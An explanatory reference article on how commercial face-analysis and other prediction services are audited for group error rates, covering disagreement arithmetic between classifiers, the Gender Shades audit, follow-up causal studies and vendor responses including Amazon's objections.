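# How commercial machine-learning services disagree, and whom their errors fall on

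## How commercial prediction services are tested for group differences

A prediction service is a classifier that a company runs on its own computers and rents out over the internet. A customer sends in a photograph, a recording or a piece of text, and the service returns a label such as "male", "angry" or "toxic", or a transcript of what a caller said. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell such services, as do smaller firms such as Face++, a Chinese seller of face analysis. Programmers reach them through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for requests and answers between two programs. The business is called machine learning as a service (MLaaS). Two vendors can return different labels for the same photograph, and one vendor's mistakes can fall mostly on one group of people. Researchers test for both problems by sending the same inputs to several vendors and comparing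 the results.

*Out of Context* (Lewicki, Lee and colleagues, 2023) sorts commercial machine-learning services by how much control the customer keeps. Platforms that build a custom model from the customer's own data leave the most control, and finished products for a single industry, such as software that ranks job candidates, leave the least. Prediction services fall in between. The model is ready-made, the customer pays per request, and the typical buyer is a developer who can program but need not know any machine learning. The buyer doesn't have to supply training data, hardware or months of work. Prices are also low. *HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) reports that recognising the emotion on a face cost $15 per 10,000 images at Google in 2022, $10 at Microsoft and $5 at Face++.

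Suppose a firm builds advertising screens for shopping centres and wants to count the men and women who walk past. A vendor trains the face-analysis model and keeps it and the training data on its own servers. A developer at the screen company chooses the vendor, writes the code that sends it the camera images, and decides how to use the results. The shopper being classified has no contract with either company and usually cannot find out which service labelled her, or that another would have labelled her differently.

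The vendor and the developer also have incomplete information. Lewicki and colleagues point out that the vendor does not know what its customers use the service for. The developer can neither inspect the model nor change it. Real chains are often longer. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) distinguishes six roles, from infrastructure suppliers to consumers, and *Position is Power* (2025) uses the term "accountability horizon" for how little each firm can see of the rest of the chain.

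Amazon sells its prediction services through its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). *Amazon Rekognition Face Liveness*, an AWS service description from 2023, recommends that customers assess any AI service on their own content for each use. This is partly sensible, since the vendor has never seen the customer's content, such as images from a shopping centre's cameras. But many developers buy a ready-made model because they lack the data and expertise to do this assessment.

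### One request and its answer

The documentation for Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service, includes an example request and its response. The request asks for every attribute the service can return for one stored photograph, MyFriend.jpg. The response is structured text that locates one face, with a confidence of 100, and lists the face's attributes, most with a label and a separate confidence score. The service labels gender "Male" at 99.57 and smile "false" at 93.45, and it scores "calm" at 72.80, well above seven other emotions.

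According to AWS's *FaceDetail* reference page, each score in the reply runs from 0 to 100 and applies to one determination. The 100 therefore reflects only the service's confidence that it found a face. The reply doesn't show how often a "Male" label scored at 99.57 is wrong, or for whom.

The gender label also has only two values, and AWS warns that it is based on how a face looks in one image and is unsuitable for determining anyone's gender identity. The service might label a male actor in a wig and earrings as female. AWS considers the label best suited to totals over many people, which is roughly what the shopping centre wants. But totals will also be wrong if the errors are mostly in one direction. A service that mistakes many women for men and hardly any men for women will undercount women.

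Vendors format their replies differently, so to compare them, Chen and colleagues reduce each classifier's reply to a predicted label and a confidence score. Developers often filter labels by score, for instance by accepting those above 90 and passing the rest to a human.

### Error rates by group

Anyone with an account can buy access to these services, so researchers can test them through black-box audits, which use only the inputs sent to a service and the outputs it returns. The auditors collect inputs whose correct answers they already know, record which group each person belongs to, send the inputs to the service and count the mistakes for each group. At 2022 prices, running 400 portraits through all three emotion services would have cost only $1.20, but collecting and labelling the portraits takes much more work.

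Auditors cannot tell from such an audit why a service fails, because they see neither the model nor its training data. The result needs a date, since the vendor can replace the model without telling anyone. Such audits work best for services that anyone can buy. For the finished industry products, Lewicki and colleagues note, outsiders can often see only a demonstration that the vendor controls.

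The basic measure is the subgroup error rate, the share of a group's inputs that a service gets wrong. Here are invented figures for two services that label portraits as male or female, with 100 portraits in each group:

| Group | Service A, wrong | Service B, wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men with lighter skin | 1 | 2 |
| Women with lighter skin | 5 | 4 |
| Men with darker skin | 4 | 4 |
| Women with darker skin | 20 | 20 |
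| All 400 portraits | 30 (7.5%) | 30 (7.5%) |

The error gap is the difference between the highest and the lowest subgroup error rate of one service. Its size depends on how the auditors cut up the data. If they split Service A's results by sex alone, the service errs on 12.5% of women and 2.5% of men, a gap of 10 percentage points. Splitting by skin colour alone gives 12% against 3%, a gap of 9. But the gap between women with darker skin and men with lighter skin is 19 points. A group defined by two attributes at once, like each of the four in the table, is an intersectional subgroup. Cutting by one attribute averages the women with darker skin together with people whom the service handles well, and nearly half of the gap disappears. (Chen and colleagues compute the same quantity from accuracies, as the best group's minus the worst group's, and call it group disparity.)

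Dividing people into narrower groups makes the measured error rates less certain, because each added attribute leaves fewer people in each group. If a service makes 20 mistakes in 100 portraits, the usual 95% interval for its true error rate runs from about 13% to 29%. Comparing the highest and lowest of many noisy rates also tends to exaggerate the gap. When a service finds no face in a portrait, auditors can count that as an error or leave the portrait out. Leaving such portraits out makes a service look better if it often misses the faces of one group.

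### Two services and the same person

The invented figures show whether a service makes more errors on one group than another, but they don't show whether Services A and B disagree about the same woman. Each service errs on 20 of the 100 women with darker skin, and these could be the same 20 women or 40 different ones.

How often services disagree and whether their error rates differ between groups are separate questions. Two copies of a model that errs more often on one group have the same error gap and never disagree. Two services that each err on 20% of every group have no error gap, but they may still disagree about many people, because they can err on different ones. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) draws the same distinction in comparing human vision with neural networks. Equal accuracy does not show whether two decision makers err on the same inputs, so one has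 to compare them input by input.

The disagreement rate is the share of inputs to which two services give different labels. For a task with two labels it follows from three numbers. Write e₁ and e₂ for the two services' error rates on a group, and b for the share of the group that both get wrong. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, sort the inputs for any pair of classifiers into four cells, which in this notation hold the following shares:

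| | Service 2 right | Service 2 wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Service 1 right | 1 − e₁ − e₂ + b | e₂ − b |
| Service 1 wrong | e₁ − b | b |

When both services are right, they give the same label. When both are wrong, they also give the same label, because there is only one wrong label to give. They disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong:

disagreement = (e₁ − b) + (e₂ − b) = e₁ + e₂ − 2b

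Kim (2026) writes the same identity differently in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, with the pair's average error rate equal to b plus half the disagreement.

For the women with darker skin, e₁ and e₂ are both 20%, so the disagreement is 40% − 2b. The overlap b can be anything from 0% to 20%.

| How the errors overlap | Both wrong (b) | Disagreement | At least one wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
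| The same 20 women | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 12 women in common | 12% | 16% | 28% |
| Unrelated errors | 4% | 32% | 36% |
| No woman in common | 0% | 40% | 40% |

The 4% baseline applies if the two services' errors are unrelated. Service B then errs on 20% of the women whom Service A gets wrong, just as it does on the rest, and 20% of 20% is 4%. Real services' errors probably overlap more than that, if only because a blurred photograph is hard for all of them.

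If both services mislabel the same 20 women, the outcome is worst for those women, because changing vendor would not help them. If these were the only two services on the market, this would be systemic failure, meaning that every service examined gets the same person wrong. Auditors look for it with a failure matrix, a table with a row for each person and a column for each service. If the errors do not overlap, every woman mislabeled by one service would have got the right label from the other, but twice as many women depend on which vendor the developer chose.

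Auditors can measure disagreement without knowing the right answers, by sending the same photographs to both services. If an audit has published both error rates on a two-label task, rearranging the formula gives the share of photographs that both services get wrong, b = (e₁ + e₂ − disagreement) / 2. Even without published error rates, if two services disagree on 30% of inputs, their error rates must average at least 15%. High agreement does not show that error rates are low, because both services may be wrong on the same inputs.

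Two models with different error rates must disagree on some inputs. The share of inputs that both get wrong cannot exceed the smaller error rate, so they disagree at least as often as the difference between e₁ and e₂. Their disagreement is at most the sum of the two rates. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two versions of one model, 90% and 91% accurate, whose predictions may differ on as little as 1% of inputs or as much as 19%. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves the upper limit and notes that two models can make errors without disagreeing.

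### Tasks with more than two labels

A service that recognises emotions may choose among seven labels or more. Shown a neutral face, one service may return "sad" and another "angry". Both are wrong and they still disagree, which cannot happen with two labels. The formula then needs a further term, d, for the share of inputs that both services get wrong with different labels:

disagreement = e₁ + e₂ − 2b + d

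*How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) includes a term of this kind in its decomposition of disagreement. Two services that each err on 20% of a group can still disagree on anywhere from 0% to 40% of it, but the disagreement rate becomes harder to interpret. If both fail on the same 20 women, they may now disagree about none of them or all 20, depending on whether their wrong answers match. Disagreement no longer implies that either service was right, and one cannot calculate the joint failures from it.

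Auditors can avoid this problem by scoring each answer as right or wrong before they compare services. Geirhos and colleagues do this for any number of labels. The expression e₁ + e₂ − 2b is then exact again, but it measures the share of inputs on which exactly one service is right. Speech recognition is an extreme case because a transcript can take almost any form, and two faulty transcripts of a long sentence will rarely match word for word. Auditors of speech recognition mostly use the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken.

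### Room for disagreement, and different victims

Services A and B err on 1% and 2% of the men with lighter skin, so they can disagree about at most 3% of these men. For the women with darker skin, the limit is 40%. The limit is higher for groups with higher error rates. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, prove a bound of this form for models of nearly equal accuracy. If the best model has error rate e and a competing model's error rate is at most e + ε, their predictions differ on at most 2e + ε of the data.

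The bound is only an upper limit on disagreement, and the services may disagree much less if they fail on the same people. Still, chance alone would produce much of the disagreement the bound allows. If their errors were unrelated, A and B would disagree on 3% of the men with lighter skin and 32% of the women with darker skin. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) makes the general point that accurate classifiers should agree more often than inaccurate ones, even before any shared cause is considered. An auditor who finds that vendors disagree far more about one group may therefore have only rediscovered that group's higher error rates.

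Geirhos and colleagues separate the two with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement and divides the result by its maximum possible value. Kappa is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they overlap completely. When the services share 12 of their 20 failures, they agree on 84% of the women, against 68% expected by chance, so kappa is (84 − 68) / (100 − 68) = 0.5.

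Classifiers with equal error rates can make their errors on entirely different people. Marx and colleagues construct a case with 100 data points and four classifiers, each wrong on 25 points. No two classifiers share an error, so any two differ on 50 points, and every point is misclassified by exactly one of the four. These are small mathematical models fitted to the same data, much simpler than commercial products, but the same arithmetic applies to both. A buyer comparing error rates would see 25% four times and have no reason to prefer one classifier to another, even though the choice determines which 25 points are mislabeled.

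## Gender Shades: three face-analysis services and one set of portraits

Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, ran her profile picture through four online demonstrations of face analysis. Two found no face and the other two got her gender wrong, she reports on the MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* project page. The failures could have been peculiar to her face, so she collected many others. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) sent the same 1,270 portraits to three commercial services and counted the wrong gender labels for each combination of sex and skin colour. Women with darker skin made up about a fifth of the portraits but well over half of each service's errors.

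### Portraits from six parliaments

The existing test sets contained too few women with darker skin. IJB-A, a benchmark from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, showed 500 public figures, of whom 79.6% had lighter skin and just 22 were women with darker skin. A service could have mislabelled all 22 and still scored above 95% overall. In Adience, a set of photographs from the website Flickr, 86.2% of the people had lighter skin. Its makers had also gathered the images with face-detection software, so any face the software missed was left out.

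Buolamwini and Gebru used official portraits of members of parliament from three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three Nordic ones (Iceland, Finland and Sweden). All six parliaments rank high for their share of women, and the populations of the two groups of countries lie near opposite ends of the range of human skin colour. The portraits were public and the politicians' names were known. The portraits are also easy to analyse, because the politicians face the camera in steady light with a neutral or smiling expression. Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday snapshots.

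Three people, including both authors, labelled each portrait for sex and skin type, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. They judged sex from the politician's name, title and appearance. For skin type they used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to describe how skin reacts to sunlight, from type I (burns very easily) to type VI (never burns). Gender Shades groups types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. With only two groups, a labeller who misjudges a photograph by one type is less likely to put it in the wrong group. The paper uses skin type instead of race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers a wide range of skin colours.

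Gender Shades tested the services in April and May 2017. It included Microsoft and IBM because they had large shares of the market. Google offered no gender classifier at the time. Face++ was included because earlier research had found that face recognition systems developed in Western and in Asian countries each work better on their own populations. The portraits are a poor test of that finding, since none of the six countries they come from is in Asia. No vendor disclosed its training data or reported its accuracy on a public benchmark.

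### The error rates

The table gives the published error rates. The numbers of portraits follow from the paper's percentages.

| Group | Portraits | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women with darker skin | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Men with darker skin | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Women with lighter skin | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% (should be about 9.8%) | 7.1% |
| Men with lighter skin | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
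| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Error gap | | 20.8 points | 33.8 points | 34.4 points |

Face++ and IBM have almost the same error rate on women with darker skin, but they differ widely on men with darker skin. Face++ rarely mislabels men of any skin colour, and nearly all its errors are women labelled male. IBM mislabels 12.0% of men with darker skin, about 17 times the Face++ rate. A developer whose users were mostly African men would have had good reason to prefer Face++, and one whose users were mostly lighter-skinned women would have done best with Microsoft.

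Part of the Face++ pattern may come from its choice of cut-off. A classifier usually computes a score, and the vendor decides how high it must be for the service to return "male". A low cut-off leads to fewer errors on men but more on women. Buolamwini and Gebru criticise all three vendors for giving customers no way to change it.

Only IBM's service returned a confidence score with each label. The scores were close to 1 for people with lighter skin and ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for women with darker skin. A developer who sends low-scoring labels to a human for review would therefore send more of these women's labels. However, a later test of IBM's service, described below, found that many of its wrong labels had very high confidence scores.

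### What the "error rate" counts

The paper defines its error rate as 1 − PPV, where PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of a service's "female" labels that are correct. By that definition, an error rate of 20.3% for women would mean that a fifth of the faces labelled "female" belonged to men. The figure is more naturally read as the share of women the service mislabelled, which is a different quantity. Readers can tell from the paper's own numbers which of the two it reports.

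If the rates are shares of each group, IBM mislabelled 94 of 271 women with darker skin (34.7%) and 21 of 296 women with lighter skin (7.1%). That makes 115 of 567 women, or 20.3%, which matches the paper's figure for women. IBM also mislabelled 38 men with darker skin and 1 with lighter skin.

IBM labeled 452 women and 39 men "female". Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people labeled female who are women, is therefore 452/491, or 92.1%. The paper prints this figure for IBM and women in the row headed "TPR", the true positive rate, which is the share of women labeled female. The PPV and TPR row headings appear to be swapped, so the error rates in the table above are ordinary subgroup error rates.

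Both kinds of mistake matter to the shopping centre that wants to count its visitors. IBM's service would have counted 491 women where there were 567, a shortfall of 13%. Among people with darker skin, it would have counted 215 women instead of 271, a shortfall of 21%.

"Gender Shades" misprints the Face++ error rate for women with lighter skin as 6.0%, when its other figures imply 9.8%. The published error rate for all 681 people with lighter skin is 4.7%, or 32 errors. Three of those errors were on men, which leaves 29 on the 296 women. Buolamwini's master's thesis, which has the same main title and reports an earlier analysis of the same audit, gives 9.86%.

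### Faces that got no label

The thesis, Buolamwini (2017), in *Gender Shades*, also makes it possible to work out how often a service returned no gender at all. It gives error rates for the faces that each service detected, along with each group's share of the errors. Face++, for example, made 2 errors on men with darker skin at a rate of 0.69%, so it must have labelled 290 of them. The thesis counts 315 such men, which leaves 25 without a label. Repeating this for every group and service gives the following numbers (this reference's own calculation):

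| Portraits without a label | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women with darker skin (281) | 6 | 13 | 5 |
| Men with darker skin (315) | 18 | 25 | 11 |
| Women with lighter skin (285) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Men with lighter skin (389) | 0 | 1 | 7 |

The group sizes differ a little from the paper's because a research assistant, rather than a dermatologist, assigned the skin types in the thesis.

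Of the 88 missing labels, 78 belong to people with darker skin. Counting them as failures affects Face++ most, raising its failure rate on men with darker skin from 0.7% to 8.6%. Face++ appears to do well on this group largely because the lower figure leaves out the men whose faces it did not find. The photographs may partly explain the missing labels, since 32 of the 40 portraits that Face++ left unlabelled came from Senegal and Rwanda, whose portraits vary more in pose and lighting.

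### Do IBM and Face++ fail the same women?

IBM and Face++ each mislabel about 94 of the 271 women with darker skin. Their disagreement must lie between the difference and the sum of their error rates. For the published table, ignoring undetected faces, that gives the following limits (again this reference's own calculation):

| Group | IBM error | Face++ error | Lowest possible disagreement | Highest possible disagreement |
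| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women with darker skin | 34.7% | 34.5% | 0.2% | 69.2% |
| Men with darker skin | 12.0% | 0.7% | 11.3% | 12.7% |
| Men with lighter skin | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

For the men, the error rates alone nearly determine how often IBM and Face++ disagree. Face++ is almost always right about darker-skinned men, so it disagrees with IBM on nearly every one that IBM gets wrong. Switching from IBM to Face++ would have corrected the label for at least 11.3% of these men.

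The table doesn't show whether the two services made errors on practically the same 94 women with darker skin or on two entirely separate groups. If their errors were unrelated, both services would have made errors on about 32 of the women, and the disagreement rate would be 45%.

Adding Microsoft does not narrow this down. All three services might have mislabeled the same 56 women, or there might be no woman whom all three mislabeled. The three error rates add up to 90%, so as many as nine in ten of the women with darker skin could have received a wrong label from at least one service. That extreme is unlikely, but ruling it out would require the individual results, and the paper publishes only totals.

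### Are the photographs to blame?

Almost everyone with darker skin in the benchmark is a member of an African parliament, and the European portraits tend to be sharper and vary less in pose. The services' errors might therefore be due to differences in the photographs rather than in the people. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this on the 437 South African portraits, which match the European ones in resolution, have the most consistent pose and lighting in the benchmark, and include 91 people with lighter skin.

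| South Africa | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women with darker skin | 23.8% | 36.0% | 33.1% |
| Men with darker skin | 0.0% | 0.5% | 5.7% |
| Women with lighter skin | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Men with lighter skin | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

The error rates for women with darker skin hardly change, which is good evidence that the photographs aren't the main reason for the errors in that group. The zero error rates for women with lighter skin are weaker evidence because there are only 27 women in that group. (*Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*, from 2020, mistakenly quotes the first row as the result for the whole benchmark.)

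The control is less reassuring for men with darker skin, because IBM's error rate for them falls by half, from 12.0% to 5.7%, when only the South African portraits are counted. In the thesis, IBM mislabels 24% of the Senegalese men and 21% of the Rwandan men whose faces it detected, against 6% of the South African men with darker skin. Worse photographs could explain the difference, but so could darker skin, since the Senegalese politicians have the darkest skin on average. The Senegalese and Rwandan portraits include nobody with lighter skin, so they can't be used to separate the two explanations.

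### Is skin colour the cause?

Even if all the photographs were taken under the same conditions, women with darker skin may differ from the other groups in hairstyle, make-up or face shape. Buolamwini and Gebru raise this possibility and suggest that skin colour may be correlated with features that were rare in the vendors' training data.

In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) tried to isolate the effect of skin colour by editing the photographs. They worked at IBM, one of the three audited vendors. They collected 1,204 portraits from the same parliaments and used IBM's service as of August 2018, after IBM had replaced the 2017 version. The new version still mislabelled 17.5% of the women with darker skin and at most 1.5% of any other group.

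Skin pixels in these portraits differ mainly in brightness and hardly at all in hue, so the researchers changed only brightness. One method shifts the brightness of the whole image by a fixed amount. The other, optimal transport, adjusts the brightness values so that their distribution matches that of another person's skin, and the results look more natural. The researchers lightened the women with darker skin, darkened the women with lighter skin, and sent the edited portraits back to IBM.

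Changing the skin tone in the portraits barely moved most scores. Lightening it corrected the label for 5 of 212 women with darker skin using the first method and 9 using the second. Darkening it for the 296 women with lighter skin produced no new errors with the first method and 2 with the second. The researchers concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect.

That conclusion is a little too strong. The service had mislabelled only 33 to 37 of the 212 women, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses, so those were the only labels that lightening could have corrected. It corrected roughly one in seven of these errors with the first method and one in four with the second. The more realistic method also moved the women's average score slightly towards "female", a shift that was statistically significant in the paper's own test. Still, more than 70% of the errors remained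 with either method, so colour alone cannot explain most of them.

Hair was the next suspect. Of the 33 misclassified women with darker skin whom the researchers examined, 29 had short hair. IBM's accuracy by hair length was:

| | Short hair | Long hair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women with darker skin | 75% | 92% |
| Women with lighter skin | 90% | 99.5% |

Short hair goes with more errors among women with darker skin and women with lighter skin, and 72% of the first group had short hair, against 46% of the second. But among women with the same hair length, errors are still more common for those with darker skin. These figures do not fully fit the accuracies reported elsewhere in the paper, so the direction of the differences is more trustworthy than their exact sizes. The gap persisted when the researchers trained new classifiers on faces cropped to exclude hair. One of these, built on facial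 features from IBM's software, correctly classified about 66% of the women with darker skin and 81% of the women with lighter skin.

This shows that a classifier can produce the gap when hair isn't visible, but IBM's service was given images that included hair and may still have used it. The researchers couldn't inspect IBM's classifier, so for their last experiment they used one they had trained on celebrity photographs. The experiment suggests that lips, eyes and cheeks, and particularly make-up, are enough to produce a "female" label.

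In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues from Amazon Web Services, MIT and Caltech instead used artificial faces. They produced these with an image generator, in sets of eight that vary in skin colour, hair length and apparent gender while the rest of the face stays roughly the same. Human annotators recorded how each face looked, including its age, make-up and facial hair. After the researchers discarded unconvincing and ambiguous images and those of children and teenagers, 5,335 faces remained.

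Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two classifiers of their own. On a replica of the parliamentary portraits, both erred most on women with darker skin, as the commercial services had. On the matched artificial faces, skin colour had a negligible effect, but gender, hair length, facial hair, make-up and age all mattered. Women with short hair suffered more errors than women with long hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that the parliamentary portraits don't separate the effects of hair length and skin colour, because almost none of the women with lighter skin have short hair. This conflicts with the 46% that Muthukumar and colleagues counted by hand, so the two teams evidently defined "short" differently.

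The artificial faces have their own confounders. When the generator turned a man with darker skin into a woman, it tended to add earrings, which may have made those women unusually easy to classify and hidden a weakness in the classifiers. The generator had also learned mostly from white faces. The experiment did not include any commercial service because the researchers wanted models that others could rebuild.

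Both teams agree that skin colour itself has little effect, and both studied it by holding the rest of the face constant. This comparison helps engineers decide what to fix. Balakrishnan and colleagues would add short-haired women and long-haired men of all races to the training data, whereas the original audit might suggest adding more women with darker skin. But the comparison is the wrong way to judge whether the services treat groups unequally. If women in one country often wear their hair short and a classifier treats short hair as a sign that someone is a man, it will mislabel those women more often, whether or not their skin colour contributes. Buolamwini's 2017 thesis gives a nearly identical example.

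These experiments also don't rule out the training data as a cause. A model trained on few images of African women could fail on their hairstyles or facial features even if the brightness of their skin had no effect. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, a 2026 study of image generators, still attributes the Gender Shades errors partly to unbalanced training data. This is plausible, but the audit could not establish it because the vendors never disclosed their training data.

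### Two sexes and six skin types

All three services offered only the labels "male" and "female", and none of the vendors explained whether these referred to biological sex or gender identity. The auditors labeled each politician according to whether people perceive them as a man or a woman. An error in the table therefore means that the service's label, based only on the photograph, differed from that of a person who also knew the politician's name and title. The audit did not identify transgender people, so it has no error rate for them, and it had no correct label for anyone who is neither a man nor a woman.

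The Fitzpatrick scale is also crude for this purpose. Three of its six types can apply to people seen as white, which leaves only three for most of the world's population. According to the thesis, its descriptions fit people of Asian origin with fair skin and dark eyes badly. The boundary that matters most in the audit, between types III and IV, is hard to see. In *Fairness is in the details* (2025), three non-expert annotators so rarely agreed on whether a face was type III or IV that the researchers merged the two types.

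The boundary between types III and IV is a limited problem for these portraits because, by the thesis's count, only 17% of the politicians have either skin type. The choice of countries left few people in the middle of the scale. Replacing a research assistant's labels with a dermatologist's also made little difference to the main result. The error rates for women with darker skin were 19.6%, 33.6% and 34.4% in the thesis and 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7% in the paper.

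Microsoft's error rate on men with darker skin rose sharply, from 1.7% in the thesis to 6.0% in the paper. New skin labels cannot account for the increase, because the thesis records only six Microsoft errors across all men, while the paper's rates imply about 19. Neither text explains the increase.

A benchmark for a wider population would need more people from the middle of the scale and finer distinctions among them. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) uses ten skin tones instead of six types. Dividing the 1,270 portraits in *Gender Shades* by ten tones and by sex would leave an average of about 64 people in each group.

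## What vendors changed after Gender Shades, and face analysis today

Microsoft, IBM and Face++ all replaced their gender classifiers within about six months of receiving the Gender Shades results. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) sent the same parliamentary portraits to the new versions in August 2018 and found smaller error gaps at all three. They also tested Amazon and the small face-recognition company Kairos, which Gender Shades had not named. Both mislabelled women with darker skin about as often as the named vendors had in 2017.

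### Warning the vendors before publication

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually report it to the maker in private, allow time for a fix, and only then publish. They call this coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Raji and Buolamwini describe how Gender Shades followed the same pattern, and propose "coordinated bias disclosure" as a standard procedure:

1. In April and May 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru tested the three services and documented the errors.
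2. On 19 December 2017 they sent the paper to Microsoft, IBM and Face++, with the company names left out.
3. On 9 February 2018 *The New York Times* reported the results and linked to the published paper, which named the companies.
4. On 24 February 2018 they presented the paper at an academic conference on fairness in computing. The public release included results for IBM's updated service, because the security procedure has researchers publish the vendor's response along with the flaw.

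The vendors had 52 days between the private notice and the press coverage. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. If those days are counted from the December notice, IBM's version came out the day before the conference and the other two in late June. Microsoft's change log lists a significantly improved gender label under May 2018, so its customers may have had the new classifier some weeks earlier.

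Naming several competitors at once puts pressure on all of them. Raji and Buolamwini argue that once one vendor announces a fix, the others look bad until they follow. An audit that hides the vendors' names or covers only one company doesn't create this pressure.

### The same portraits, fifteen months later

Raji and Buolamwini ran the new test on 21 August 2018. As in the original audit, they left out portraits in which a service found no face. The table's 2018 rates for Microsoft and Face++ are calculated from the published reductions.

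| Service | Women with darker skin, May 2017 | Women with darker skin, August 2018 | Error gap, May 2017 | Error gap, August 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 20.8 points | 1.52 points |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 34.4 points | 16.71 points |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.50% | not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.37% | not tested | 31.37 points |

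Women with darker skin still had the highest error rate at every service. But the three named vendors narrowed their gaps without making more errors on other people. Their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, and their error rates for men with lighter skin did not rise.

Microsoft's new classifier misclassified only about 1.5% of the women with darker skin in the same portraits, so a classifier could overcome any flaws in the photographs, which had seemed a possible cause of some of the earlier errors.

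On its own copy of the benchmark, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for women with darker skin, much lower than the 16.97% in the table, which Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM counted only labels with a confidence score above 99%, whereas Raji and Buolamwini took whichever of the two labels scored higher. A developer who uses every label gets an error rate of roughly 17%. Discarding labels that score below 99% lowers the rate to IBM's figure, but some of the remaining labels are still wrong, and some women get no label at all.

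### Did the audit cause the improvement?

Microsoft and IBM both cited Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, so the audit very probably had some influence, though it is harder to say how much.

IBM had started work on its new model before the December notice. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson AI system, told MIT News in February 2018 that the company had been working on it for "roughly eight to nine months", which puts the start at around May or June 2017, about when Buolamwini was finishing the first round of tests. He said the model was not specifically a response to the paper, although IBM had taken up the paper's questions and benchmark.

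Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not named and which did badly, are not a reliable control group because nobody had measured them in 2017. Amazon's error rate on women with darker skin might have fallen from 50% to 31% over the same months, or not changed at all. Raji and Buolamwini also did not pick the two companies at random. They chose Amazon because it was promoting face recognition to police, and Kairos because it had already responded publicly to Gender Shades, which makes it a poor example of a company the audit had not reached.

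Women with darker skin gained the most, but this is also weaker evidence than it looks. The three services had mislabelled at most 0.8% of men with lighter skin in 2017, so results for that group could hardly improve. Any general improvement in the classifiers would have most helped the groups with the most errors. Separating the effect of being named from ordinary progress would require error rates at both dates for services that nobody had named. The three-year record that Chen and colleagues collected, discussed later, is closer to this.

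The vendors may also have tuned their classifiers to this particular test. The auditors had not given the portraits to any company before August 2018, but that only partly guards against tuning, because the paper explained how to collect them and IBM had done so.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon answered the paper a day after its publication in January 2019. Matt Wood, the general manager of artificial intelligence at AWS, called the research misleading in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*.

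Wood's main complaint was that the researchers had tested the wrong feature. Rekognition's facial analysis describes a face (smiling, bearded, female), while its facial recognition compares faces to find the same person. The two use different technology and training data. Police use recognition, so an error rate for gender labels does not show how often Rekognition would point them to the wrong suspect.

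This is correct, and the paper had invited the complaint with its stated aim of exposing weaknesses in "commercial facial recognition products". But the 31% was a true error rate for something Amazon was selling. In her reply, summarised in Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*, Buolamwini adds that police can use a gender label to narrow a search, and that neither feature works for people whose faces the software fails to detect.

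Wood also objected that the paper did not state its confidence threshold, and said that results are very different at the recommended level. However, AWS recommends the 99% threshold for police who match faces. The default for matching was 80%, according to an Amazon statement excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). Buolamwini answered that a wrong answer can still get a high confidence score, and that many users keep the default settings. A spokesperson for one police customer, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold."

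The choice of threshold changed IBM's error rate from 17% to 3.5%, which supports Wood's point about thresholds. But a threshold can hide a problem if most of the discarded labels belong to one group. An audit that applies a threshold should report both the errors among the accepted labels and the share of each group left without a label.

Wood's best objection was that Amazon had significantly improved Rekognition in November 2018, after the test and before publication. AWS then ran the new version on more than 12,000 images, of 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in gender accuracy between the groups. With about 1,000 African American women in the sample, an error rate near 31% would have been obvious. Outsiders could not tell whether the new version was far better or AWS's photographs were far easier to classify, because the post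 gave no error rates and did not identify the images.

In an open letter, a group of AI researchers defended the audit and asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. According to DevClass, they pointed out that ethnicity cannot stand in for skin type in such a test. The signatories included Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS, according to Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition*.

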